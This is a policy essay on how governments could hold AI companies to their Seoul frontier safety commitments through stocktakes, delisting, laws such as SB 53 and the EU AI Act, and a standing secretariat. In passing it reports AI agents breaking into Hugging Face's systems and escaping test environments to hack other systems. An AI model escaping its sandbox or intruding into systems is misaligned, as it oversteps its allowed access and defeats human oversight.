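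Negotiators should copy the Paris Agreement's requirement that each new national plan go further than the last, a rule that has received less attention in AI policy. The Seoul text lets a company change its approach in either direction as long as it explains why, so participants in a stocktake on those terms could only note the explanation. If negotiators want to lock in old promises, they need a presumption that new targets will be at least as strict, and a company that wants to loosen one should have to defend the change in the public session.

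Companies may respond by staying away. Dennis and colleagues were right to worry about participation, since an executive who expects hostile questions can claim a scheduling conflict. The published entry at least limits what a company gains by not attending, because the assessment comes out either way. Its absence could also bring bad publicity.

### Hosts with guests to protect

A host spends months persuading famous executives to attend and may hope they will announce an investment there, so it has little reason to present a list of promises their companies have broken. The conflict is sharper when one of the companies is from the host's own country. South Korea co-hosted in 2024 with Samsung and Naver among the signatories, and France hosted in 2025 with Mistral AI, which the Midas Project named among the companies that had missed part of the promise. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*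 (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger in letting one host set the agenda with little input from others. Switzerland has no signatory of its own, so Geneva is a better place than most to start taking stock.

Neutrality might not be enough, because governments can also be polite to other countries' companies. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI, among others, to a working lunch with the leaders. A month earlier, the G7's digital ministers had met as the OECD updated its questionnaire for AI companies, which is part of a reporting scheme the G7 commissioned. Yet the leaders did not mention the scheme in their texts, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They may have raised companies' reports in private. Still, if the G7 can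 overlook its own reporting scheme, a summit host could easily overlook an assessment that embarrasses its guests.

The best protection is for signatories to agree at one summit who will assess them before the next and on what date the results will be published. This takes the decision away from the host before it has guests to worry about. The host would then only provide the venue and chair the session. It could still schedule the session at a bad time, but it could not keep journalists from reading the assessment.

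### Evidence that companies supply themselves

The GovAI proposal and PAI's hub both rely on companies' accounts of their own work. Such accounts are much more useful for finding out what a company thinks it has done than for discovering what it has not done. Hersey (2025) reported in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* that speakers at the Paris summit said companies' responses to the various voluntary reporting schemes were producing patchy results. Some thought legislation might be necessary to get a clear picture of the risks.

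Climate negotiators can compare national reports with atmospheric measurements and the IPCC's work. An AI assessor would have less evidence to work with. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, covers the science of AI risks and would help an assessor understand a company's tests, but it is not an audit of the signatories. Public documents can supply some of the missing evidence, as they did when Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments, but they mainly show what companies choose to disclose.

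An assessor could deal with this by marking the source of every finding:

| Mark | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Only the company's word supports it | "Our board reviews every major release" |
| Documented | A public document supports it | A dated framework with a threshold for biological weapons |
| Tested | An institute or another independent body has checked it | A repeated safety test with the same result |

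Most entries in a first stocktake would probably carry the weakest mark. The marks would be worth publishing, because ministers could see how much they were taking on trust, and a company that wanted a better mark could invite an institute to run the test. Publishing them would also keep the session from making a company's own claims look like an official verdict.

### Sixteen months between summits

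The gaps between summits have also grown. Seoul followed Bletchley by less than seven months, Paris came almost nine months after Seoul, and Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come about 16 months after Delhi. Dennis and colleagues thought the original pace of six to nine months suited the speed of AI development, but they recognised how hard it would be to gather heads of government that often.

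A stocktake in June 2027 would come 16 months after the Delhi summit. Since that summit, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Axios has reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that leading developers had retreated from their commitments to pause. The stocktake would examine both many months later, when the staff involved might have left and the models might no longer be in use. METR's latest full count of safety frameworks, from December 2025, would be 18 months old by then.

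More frequent stocktakes would help, and Velasco and colleagues suggest smaller interim meetings to track earlier commitments. Keeping a public record would take fewer resources. The assessor would update it whenever a company published, changed or withdrew a framework, so researchers could spot a weakened threshold within days. The company would know to expect questions about the change, and the annual session could concentrate on the company's explanation.

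The stocktake is better suited to slower failures, such as a company still not having published the framework it promised for February 2025. Emergencies call for a prompt incident report because they can't wait for a scheduled summit.

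## Removing companies from the list, and penalties in law

A company that misses the target it accepted at one stocktake can expect an awkward question at the next, and perhaps nothing worse. With delisting, the hosts would also remove the company from the official list of signatories for not doing what it promised. They would need no new law, since they would only be taking back a place they had given.

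Nobody seems to have worked out such a plan for the Seoul commitments. Wang and colleagues did not recommend removal for the White House commitments either. The closest AI proposals concern certificates. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, but the private body could revoke that protection if the developer broke the rules. The law firm Pillsbury describes a similar California bill, SB 813, which would let approved bodies decertify a system, depriving its developer of a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

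Losing either certificate would cost a company money. A place on the Seoul list brings no legal protection, so a company removed from it would lose only whatever benefit the listing has for its reputation.

### Who controls the Seoul list

According to the UK government press release from the opening day in Seoul, the UK and South Korea "secured" the commitments together. The list is on the British government's website, where British officials can edit it. The commitments, as AGORA archived them, give neither government the power to remove a company, but a British minister could probably order a removal anyway. South Korea would have good reason to object if that happened without its agreement, especially if the company was Samsung, which is South Korean.

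The update log on the official page records the names added in February 2025, but no removals. The hosts also don't mark which companies have published a safety framework. IBM, which had none in METR's December 2025 count, is listed the same way as Anthropic, which had one. The list shows only that a company made the promise, but readers could easily assume that the company also kept it.

### From a finding to readmission

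A fair removal would take six steps:

1. **Finding.** A safety institute, the stocktake's assessor or a peer review panel reports that a company has not done a specific thing.
2. **Notice.** The hosts write to a named executive, quote the clause and attach the evidence. They also mark the company's entry "framework overdue".
3. **Time to repair.** The company has 90 days to publish the missing document or show that the finding is wrong.
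4. **Decision.** The hosts check whether the company has done either. If it has done neither, removal follows automatically, under a rule that all signatories accepted beforehand.
5. **Publication.** The hosts move the name to a list of former signatories, with the date, the reason and the company's reply.
6. **Readmission.** The company can return once it has published the document and its chief executive has explained the delay in writing.

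The hosts could finish before the Geneva summit by sending notices on 1 February 2027. Repairs would then be due on 2 May, leaving a few weeks for the decision.

Deciding whether a company has broken a commitment is the hardest step to get right. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, two of them first judged each of the 480 items separately. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and vague wording was a main source of the disagreements. The researchers settled their differences by discussion, but a company facing removal would use lawyers to dispute the judgment. Delisting is therefore best kept for failures that are easy to establish, above all a missing document.

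Even then, a company such as IBM or Samsung could argue that it doesn't have to publish a framework, because the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI and none of its models is advanced enough to count. The hosts could reasonably accept this if the company said so publicly, and list it as having no frontier model until it built one, which would give readers more information than removing it from the list.

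Removing a company from the list also releases it from its promises to publish a framework and hold back a dangerous model. Keeping a list of former signatories at least lets customers see what the company once promised.

### How the UN Global Compact removes companies

The UN Global Compact has been removing companies on a large scale for almost two decades. Companies that join this voluntary UN initiative commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and must report on their progress every year. The report consists of a statement of support from the chief executive and either a completed questionnaire or a sustainability report.

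The current rules, in the UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook*, which also covers businesses, leave little room for bargaining:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Reports are due |
| After 31 July | The website shows a company with no complete report as "non-communicating" |
| 31 December | Last day to submit the missing report |
| 1 January | The Compact delists the company for "failure to communicate on progress" |

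A delisted company loses its formal relationship with the Compact and the right to use the Compact's name and logo. To return, it has to submit a valid report and a letter from its chief executive to the UN Secretary-General that explains the delisting and what the company has done about it.

Earlier rules, described in a CSRwire press release, gave companies much longer than the present five months. A company became "non-communicating" after one missed deadline and "inactive" after two, and the Compact removed it only after another year. The present period is closer to what a summit series would need.

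The UN Global Compact almost always removes companies for failing to communicate, and very rarely for misconduct. According to its *Integrity Measures Policy*, it has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor participants' performance, and "does not aspire to become a compliance based initiative". After a credible allegation of serious abuse, the company has two months to start a dialogue. The Compact may delist the company for the abuse itself only as a last resort, after the company has admitted the abuse or a court or similar body has found it guilty. A company with a poor record can therefore stay on the list for years if it files its reports on time.

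A rule like the Compact's for the Seoul commitments would remove a developer that had no framework and keep one that ignored its framework. This is a serious limitation, but the Compact's officials can apply their rule to thousands of companies without investigating any of them.

#### How many it has removed

The Compact first applied its removal policy in January 2008, when it removed 394 companies. It reported expelling 657 companies in 2014 (UN Global Compact, 2015). The 372 removed in the second half of that year were about a tenth of the participants due to report in that period. According to *The delisting dilemma* (Larsen, 2015), more than 13,000 companies had joined by 2015, and 8,300 of them were still active.

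The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* lists 20,671 participants so far, though this total includes mergers, voluntary withdrawals and organisations that are not businesses. Its *Non-Communicating Participants* lists another 4,715, including companies that missed the reporting deadline of 31 July 2026. Businesses among them that still have not reported by the end of December will be delisted on 1 January 2027.

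These removals have made the scheme smaller. *UN Global Compact Expels More Participants than New Participants Join* (Rasche, 2015) reports that the Compact expelled 130 companies in October 2015 while 116 joined, the third month that year in which it lost more than it gained. The Compact also removed more than 2,300 non-business members, and The Business of Society, a Copenhagen Business School blog, warned that this weakened the Compact's ability to form partnerships.

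The Compact could lose hundreds of companies a year and still have thousands, but the Seoul list has only 20. If the hosts removed the eight that had no framework in METR's last count, the remaining twelve would be nine American companies and one each from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The list would lose all three Chinese signatories and Mistral AI, the only French one. The hosts might still prefer a shorter list of companies that have frameworks, but they could no longer present it as an agreement between American and Chinese developers.

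#### Did the companies or their investors care?

Investors seem to penalize companies that the Compact marks "non-communicating." *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors* is an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with its expected return. The marked companies lost an average of 1.6% over five trading days. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be $1.6 billion, many times the cost of writing a safety framework.

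That figure needs some caution because it is an average over a few days and concerns the label rather than removal, and a company can still clear the label by reporting. The label also had the backing of a coalition of investors managing $1.8 trillion, which publicly named 86 listed companies that had failed to report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Companies fail UN's Global Compact*. No comparable group of investors watches the Seoul list.

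In *Does voluntary corporate citizenship pay?*, Kimbro and Cao (2011) found that companies that reported to the Compact had higher valuations and cheaper capital than those that joined but did not report. But well-run companies are probably better at both filing reports and attracting investors, so the difference does not show how much reporting itself helped.

A related scheme, the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment, provides evidence on how companies behave after they leave. It asks investors to consider environmental, social and governance issues, and can delist those that do not pay, report or meet minimum standards. *Why Do Investment Companies Abandon Sustainability?* (Zou, 2023) compared 125 fund companies that left with 1,155 that stayed. The market did not react significantly within a year. From the second year, the companies that had left attracted more money as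 their returns improved, and they moved more of it into "sin industries" and shares of companies with more controversies.

Zou takes this as a sign that membership had restrained them. But they may have left because they had already decided to change their investments. Either way, leaving did not reform them, so a host who removes an AI company should not expect it to become more careful. Any benefit from delisting would come from its effect on companies that are still listed and want to stay.

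### What a company stands to lose

Whether a company wants to stay on the list depends on the cost of each of its options. Suppose keeping a promise costs *C*, the chance of removal for breaking it is *p*, and removal would cost the company *L*. Breaking the promise then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and a company that cares only about money complies when *C* is smaller than that. It can also resign, at a cost of *Q*, and will do so if *Q* is smaller than both *C* and *p* × *L*.

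All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Company | Complying (*C*) | Chance of removal (*p*) | Loss if removed (*L*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Quitting (*Q*) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known lab | $4m | 40% | $30m | $12m | $20m | Comply |
| The same lab, with a reluctant host | $4m | 10% | $30m | $3m | $20m | Ignore the promise |
| The same lab, if it can leave quietly | $4m | 40% | $30m | $12m | $3m | Quit |
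| Little-known developer | $2m | 40% | $1m | $0.4m | $0.5m | Ignore the promise |

The well-known lab complies if the chance of removal is above about 13%, which is $4 million divided by $30 million. The threat of removal wouldn't make the little-known developer comply, because even certain removal would cost it only half as much as complying.

A formal notice changes the last row. If it raises the developer's chance of removal to 90%, the expected loss becomes $0.9 million. Resigning costs only $0.5 million, so the developer resigns. Zou describes this pattern among investors, who often asked to leave while the scheme was still discussing their failings with them. They seldom announced that they had left, and many kept advertising their dedication to sustainable investing.

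The Global Compact makes withdrawal less attractive by listing companies that withdraw as "delisted", just like those it removes, and giving the reason. It generally recommends that companies wait at least three years before reapplying if they were removed over proven wrongdoing or resigned because they could not uphold the principles. The Seoul hosts could similarly publish every resignation alongside the promises the company had not kept.

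*L* is largest for famous companies because more people would notice their removal. If OpenAI were removed, newspapers around the world would report it, OpenAI's business customers would ask questions, and legislators would cite it in hearings. Few people outside the field would hear about the removal of 01.ai.

The best-known AI developers have mostly complied already. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published frameworks by METR's count, and they averaged 74% in Wang and colleagues' scoring, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. IBM and Samsung are household names without frameworks, but Samsung's policy on frontier models influences few people's choice of phone.

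*Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?*, an analysis of 15,853 current and former business participants in the UN Global Compact, found that small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact* also found more delistings among small firms, and fewer among companies from well-governed countries.

The calculation also depends on which commitment is involved. Writing a framework costs little, but clause IV of the Seoul commitments may require a company to hold back a finished model. If that cost the well-known lab $2 billion in sales (another invented figure), a $30 million loss of reputation would be too small to change its decision, even if removal were certain. The threat of delisting can probably get companies that care about their image to publish documents, but it is too weak to stop a profitable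 release.

Finally, *L* covers only the harm that removal adds to earlier criticism. An official removal would be more embarrassing than that criticism, but by December 2025 the eight companies without frameworks had already tolerated ten months of unfavourable comparisons by outside groups.

### Labels, invitations and contracts

Some milder sanctions might work as well as removal. The simplest is the "framework overdue" mark from the second step of the procedure. The mark is easy to reverse and leaves the company bound by its promise, and the event study suggests that investors can react to a label before any company is removed.

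Hosts could also withhold invitations. At one time, the Global Compact barred "inactive" companies from its events and from using its logo, according to CSRwire. A summit version could let a company with an overdue framework attend the working sessions but keep its chief executive off the main stage. This would cost the company little money, but it would affect the person who could order the framework completed. It would work only if the rule was set before invitations went out, because a host who wanted a famous guest would otherwise find reasons for an exception.

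Public contracts could give companies a stronger financial reason to keep their commitments. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) suggests that governments should favour suppliers with strong AI governance when they buy. A ministry could ask every bidder for its current safety framework and evidence that the company had followed it. The rule would have to apply to all bidders, because if it covered only Seoul signatories, signing would put a company at a disadvantage. Governments may also hesitate to reject the best model on the market because of a missing document.

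### The argument that only law will do

Soon after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #36*. Later assessments have also been critical. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several systems of AI governance and finds that the AI labs' voluntary commitments, including those made at Seoul, have the weakest institutional design. It argues that competition erodes them, because one lab that relaxes its standards gives the others a reason to follow.

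*Beyond Training* (2026) also points out that a self-regulatory body can bind its members, but not a developer that never joined or someone who modifies a model with openly available weights. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments, so no host can remove it from the list. According to Axios, DeepSeek received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, as did two signatories, xAI and Mistral AI.

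A legislature can bind companies that did not volunteer. A company can escape a law only by stopping the activity it covers or leaving the market, which makes *Q* in the calculation above very large.

Supporters of voluntary promises can reply that the laws have borrowed heavily from them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts, including six American state bills, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. All nine call for companies to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. The state bills that stayed close to what companies already did became law, while more demanding ones failed. Legislators would have had much less to copy if companies had not already written their own frameworks.

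### Three laws that turn promises into duties

California, New York and the EU have each turned part of the Seoul text into law:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | Report within 72 hours | Deadline depends on severity |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
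| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and according to Lawfare it starts in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework. Brookings explains that they must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. This is close to the rewritten version of clause I. The law also protects employees who report certain risks or violations, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

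Under the penalty section, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law. This is the most important provision for the Seoul commitments. The attorney general could take a company to court if it released a model above its own threshold.

The company still writes the framework, so it can choose lenient thresholds. It can also loosen them later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. CSIS notes that an earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required companies to be able to shut a model down completely, and that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan does. Clause IV therefore has legal force in California only to the extent that a company's own framework includes something like it.

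One early test was discouraging, since state officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

The fines are also small for such large companies. In the invented example, the well-known lab would save $4 million by not complying and risk a $1 million fine for a single violation. Fines for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would bring bad publicity. The company might well worry more about the publicity than the fine, and delisting relies on the same pressure.

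#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The fines and starting date in the table come from her office's announcement, which also said the attorney general could sue developers that failed to file required reports or made false statements. The law is still weeks from taking effect, so no one could have been fined under it yet. Developers will have less time to report an incident than in California, but CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the act.

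According to CSIS, the first version of RAISE required outside evaluation, and legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025, but they removed both requirements before the bills became law. California now only asks developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. In 2026, Illinois made third-party evaluation compulsory with SB 315.

#### The European Union

The EU has a binding AI Act and a voluntary code of practice. The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. The code shows them how to do so, including by writing a safety and security framework, but it imposes no penalties of its own, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) stresses. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, still has to comply with the act in some other way.

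The act caps fines for general-purpose models at 3% of turnover or €15 million. The 7% figure that sometimes appears in summaries of the act applies to prohibited uses of AI. The 3% ceiling is still much higher than California's. A lab with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million, so a 5% chance of the full fine would have an expected cost of $30 million. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to inspect models and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

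The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could be unable to fine the companies for the best-known incidents of the year, even though the act allows large fines.

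### The signatories these laws miss

The state laws apply only to very large developers. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. EU law covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe.

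OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the clearest cases under both systems, and all five already had frameworks in METR's count. The eight signatories without one are much harder to reach:

| Signatory without a framework in December 2025 | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Clearest case for EU law, since it is based in Paris and sells large models |
| IBM, Samsung | Enough revenue for California's rule, but probably no model large enough |
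| Inflection AI, 01.ai | Probably too small for the state laws, and covered in the EU only if they offer a sufficiently powerful model there |
| Zhipu.ai, MiniMax | Outside the EU rules on systemic risk unless a model they offer in Europe reaches the threshold or the Commission designates it |
| Technology Innovation Institute | The same, and its models have been relatively small |

The laws and delisting have much the same weakness, because both put most pressure on the companies that had already published something. This matters less for the laws, since a company without a very powerful model poses less of the risk they address. But Seoul signatories promised a framework regardless of their revenue, and for most of these eight, no statute requires what they promised.

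The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch federal law overriding state AI laws, according to CSIS. A federal law could extend the duty to publish a framework across the country, but it could also remove California's and New York's penalties without comparable replacements.

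### Making the industry's own offer enforceable

A July 2026 proposal would combine standards that companies help write with penalties that governments impose. Two weeks earlier, at the G7 summit in Évian, Demis Hassabis had argued for a US-led standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises the leaders to accept on two conditions, without which it argues the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Governments and civil society must help set the standards, and companies must not be free to ignore them.

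Brookings's two precedents are the Financial Action Task Force, which blacklists countries, and Basel III, a set of rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis on how much capital banks must hold. The international committee that wrote the Basel rules cannot fine a bank, but national regulators put the rules into force and can punish banks that break them.

Basel is the better guide for the Seoul commitments because it applies to companies. Governments could agree on a common minimum for safety frameworks, and each would enforce it against the developers in its own market. A company could not avoid the requirement by leaving a list, and a country with no AI company of its own could still require a safety framework from any developer that wanted to sell there.

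The Brookings plan would need some changes first. Its standards mainly concern competition, such as giving other developers fair access to models and computing power, so the G7 would have to add standards for severe risks. China is not in the G7, so the plan would cover the three Chinese signatories only if they sell in a member's market. Brookings also wanted government oversight of the standards body, but by September the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing was to run without it.

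Each government would also need the legal power to enforce the standards. The EU already has this power for the most capable models. In the United States, the White House's June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary scheme for the government to test models before release, so nationwide penalties for breaking the new standards would probably require an act of Congress.

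## Who would run the process between summits

The summit series has no permanent staff who could enforce commitments or even remind companies of them, whereas California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 and the European Commission can enforce the AI Act. Each host has chosen its own agenda, guests and officials, and once the summit closes, those officials work for a government that is no longer the host. The British government's website still carries the list of Seoul signatories, although three other countries have hosted summits since Bletchley.

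The UK chose which countries to invite to Bletchley, and it and South Korea invited the same ones to Seoul. France then planned for more than 90 countries. The main topic of each summit had also largely followed the host's national priorities, Velasco and colleagues noted in a January 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Even the choice of host is informal. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), Switzerland prepared its offer to host in 2027 in close contact with India and left the final decision to the Delhi summit three weeks later.

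International summits usually grow out of an existing organisation. The UN climate convention, for example, has a permanent secretariat that organises its yearly conference. The AI summits began without such an organisation. This made them quick to set up, but when the Seoul ministers' work on risk thresholds was due at the Paris summit, nobody outside the French government was responsible for putting it on the agenda.

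### A small team that stays

The Oxford memo contains the most detailed plan for filling this gap. Its 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, as well as Chinese academics and two employees of Google DeepMind. They did not all agree with every recommendation. They compared three kinds of secretariat, the office that handles a summit's administration:

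| Option | Who does the work | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host, perhaps with a small working group | Cheap, and quick to adapt | Patchy records, and knowledge leaves with each host |
| Retained core team | A few people who stay for several summits, alongside the host's own staff | Some institutional memory without a large bureaucracy | Needs continuing money and coordination |
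| Formal secretariat | A permanent office independent of any host | Strongest follow-up on commitments | Expensive, slow to negotiate, and open to distrust if it sits in the wrong organisation |

Velasco and colleagues chose the retained team, which could grow later if the summit series did. A team of six would cost CHF 1.2 million a year, assuming CHF 200,000 per person. That is only about a fifth of the roughly CHF 6 million that the Swiss Federal Council estimates the main event in Geneva will cost, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

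A "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts would work with the team. The EU has a similar arrangement, in which three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month agenda. Governments would choose each host two years ahead, giving it time to learn what it would take over. Between the annual summits, ministers and technical officials from a core group of countries would hold an interim meeting, online if necessary, partly to track progress on earlier commitments.

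The core group would also have its own part of the summit, Track 1, which would deal with the governance of advanced AI. In Track 2, many more countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. The host would set the agenda only for Track 2. This split is practical because a session on 20 companies' safety frameworks would be easier to run with fewer participants. As the Delhi summit opened, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that it would probably not produce a meaningful agreement on governance because it was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas".

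For Track 1, Velasco and colleagues suggested 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Leading AI companies would join them, possibly as observers. The list covers every country where a Seoul signatory has its headquarters, so it suits following up the Seoul commitments. But it omits Switzerland, and only Track 1 countries could host, so under a strict reading of the memo Geneva would be ineligible, even though Velasco and colleagues also wanted hosts to be neutral.

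The plan might handle a promise made in Geneva as follows. IBM agrees in June 2027 to publish a safety framework by the end of the year. The retained team records the promise, the deadline and the name of the executive responsible. In January 2028 the team finds no framework on IBM's website and tells the interim meeting, where other governments can ask the American delegation about it. The troika (by then Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the 2029 host) puts the matter on the agenda for the 2028 summit.

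The plan has a gap at this last step, because hosts "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". The 2028 host could accept the agenda item and still leave IBM out of everything the summit published. To prevent that, the team would need permission to publish its own records whatever the host decided about the closing statement, but the memo does not provide for this.

#### The risk of building too much

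Velasco and colleagues warned that a more formal structure could reduce political support for the summit series. Heads of government put time and prestige into a summit partly because they can shape it around their own priorities. Fixed procedures would take away some of that control, and countries that felt constrained by the rules might stop coming. They thought keeping governments willing to take part would matter more than any particular design.

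This is a good reason not to start with a treaty and a large office, but a weaker argument against a few record-keepers, who would leave the host free to choose its theme, its guests and most of its programme. The host would lose only the ability to let old promises lapse unnoticed. Some hosts may value that ability, but it is hard to defend in public.

A year between summits may also be too long. After the Paris summit, de Zoete said in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* that "We can't wait 12 months" and called for summits every six months. The memo he had co-written recommended annual summits with an interim meeting. Since then the gaps between summits have grown longer, and the series still has no regular interim meeting.

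#### What had changed by July 2026

In an update published on 15 July 2026, Velasco and colleagues found that the summit series had grown and drawn in more countries. Governments had also announced hosts through 2028. That comes close to one of the memo's recommendations, although Switzerland had only 16 months' notice, compared with about two years for the 2028 host. The memo also recommended that core countries vote between competing bids, but after the Delhi summit the GNI and the CCG, whose proposals appear below, were still asking how governments would choose future hosts.

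The main parts of the plan were still missing. Hosts still set the agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc, which Velasco and colleagues thought was limiting the series' long-term effect on policy. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas, and technical meetings alongside the summits. Governments had therefore adopted the part of the plan that gives each of them a turn at publicity, but not the parts that would oblige a host to deal with its predecessors' unfinished business.

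### Four possible homes

A retained team is one of four realistic places to keep the record. The others already exist.

| Candidate | Who belongs | Companies' role | United States | China | Can it name a company that falls short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained summit team | Undecided, but the memo suggests 15 countries and the EU | Members or observers | Position unclear | On the memo's list, position unclear | Only if signatories agree |
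| OECD | Mostly rich countries | File reports | Member | Not a member | It can take a company off its own list of participants |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU in the memo's count | Give some institutes access to models | Member | Not a member | It has no such task |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN member states | Take part in discussions | Attends at working level | UN member | It has no such task |

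American support for any arrangement with real authority is uncertain. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in Delhi, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The United States still signed the summit's main statement, so it can accept a voluntary international text. A team that only recorded companies' voluntary commitments would not govern anyone, but an official who wanted to reject it could easily describe it as global governance.

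#### The OECD

The OECD has the most relevant experience. It already collects company reports under the Hiroshima framework, follows up on missing answers and keeps a public list, so it could take on the clerical work almost immediately. It also provides the secretariat for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that France and Canada launched.

China's absence from the OECD is the main difficulty. Velasco and colleagues used the OECD as their example of how a secretariat's location can damage trust. A record without the three Chinese signatories would also cover only 17 of the 20 companies.

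To get around this, the OECD could support the summits without running them. It already supports the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, though Velasco and colleagues note that this role is controversial. The troika could similarly hire OECD staff to log reports from all 20 signatories under the summit's own rules. China might still refuse, but accepting OECD record-keeping would be a smaller concession than accepting the judgement of an organisation it does not belong to.

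#### The network of safety institutes

The institutes' network has the strongest technical staff and grew out of the Seoul summit. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* calls the network "one of the most tangible policy innovations" of the summit series and recommends closer links between the institutes and the UN's work on AI.

China does not belong to this group either, and Velasco and colleagues warned that relying heavily on the network could make China feel excluded and discourage it from taking part in the summits. Most other governments that attend the summits are not members. It is also doubtful that the network could name companies, since several institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The network makes more sense as a source of evidence than as the body that maintains the list.

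#### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance so that every country could discuss the subject. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. More than 170 countries and 4,200 participants attended, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

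The UN Dialogue has the broadest membership of any candidate, and China would find it hard to object that the UN is a Western club. But the Dialogue has few of the other qualities a record-keeper needs. Its second session is in New York in May 2027, about a month before the Geneva summit, and Brookings reports that its present mandate covers no meetings after that session. Unless the General Assembly renews it, the Dialogue might not exist in 2028, so it cannot promise to check what companies do by then.

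The Dialogue also works at a very general level. Its first session ended in a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the recurring themes included closing global divides in AI, building capacity, and protecting human rights and children. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Those governments would probably not want to spend two days checking whether a company such as Samsung had published a safety framework.

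The UN's new scientific panel on AI could not easily do the job either. It has 40 members, and its three-year remit will outlast the Dialogue's current mandate. But when the panel presented its first report in July, its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. Naming companies would be even more political than recommending policy.

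UN bodies can still name companies in some cases. The Global Compact publishes thousands of company names, but those companies joined on the understanding that it could publish them. The Seoul signatories have not given the Dialogue that permission.

#### A Chinese alternative

China is also setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Brookings reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. No Western country signed. At a discussion Brookings organised that month, some participants thought the new body was more about appearances than clear commitments.

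Chinese officials still take part in the summits. In Delhi, the head of the Chinese delegation spoke in favour of deeper cooperation on AI governance and did not mention the new organisation, according to the think tank IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. But the delegation was smaller than in Paris and made fewer announcements. The new organisation makes China less likely to accept the OECD as a neutral host for the process, and the United States is no more likely to accept a host in Shanghai.

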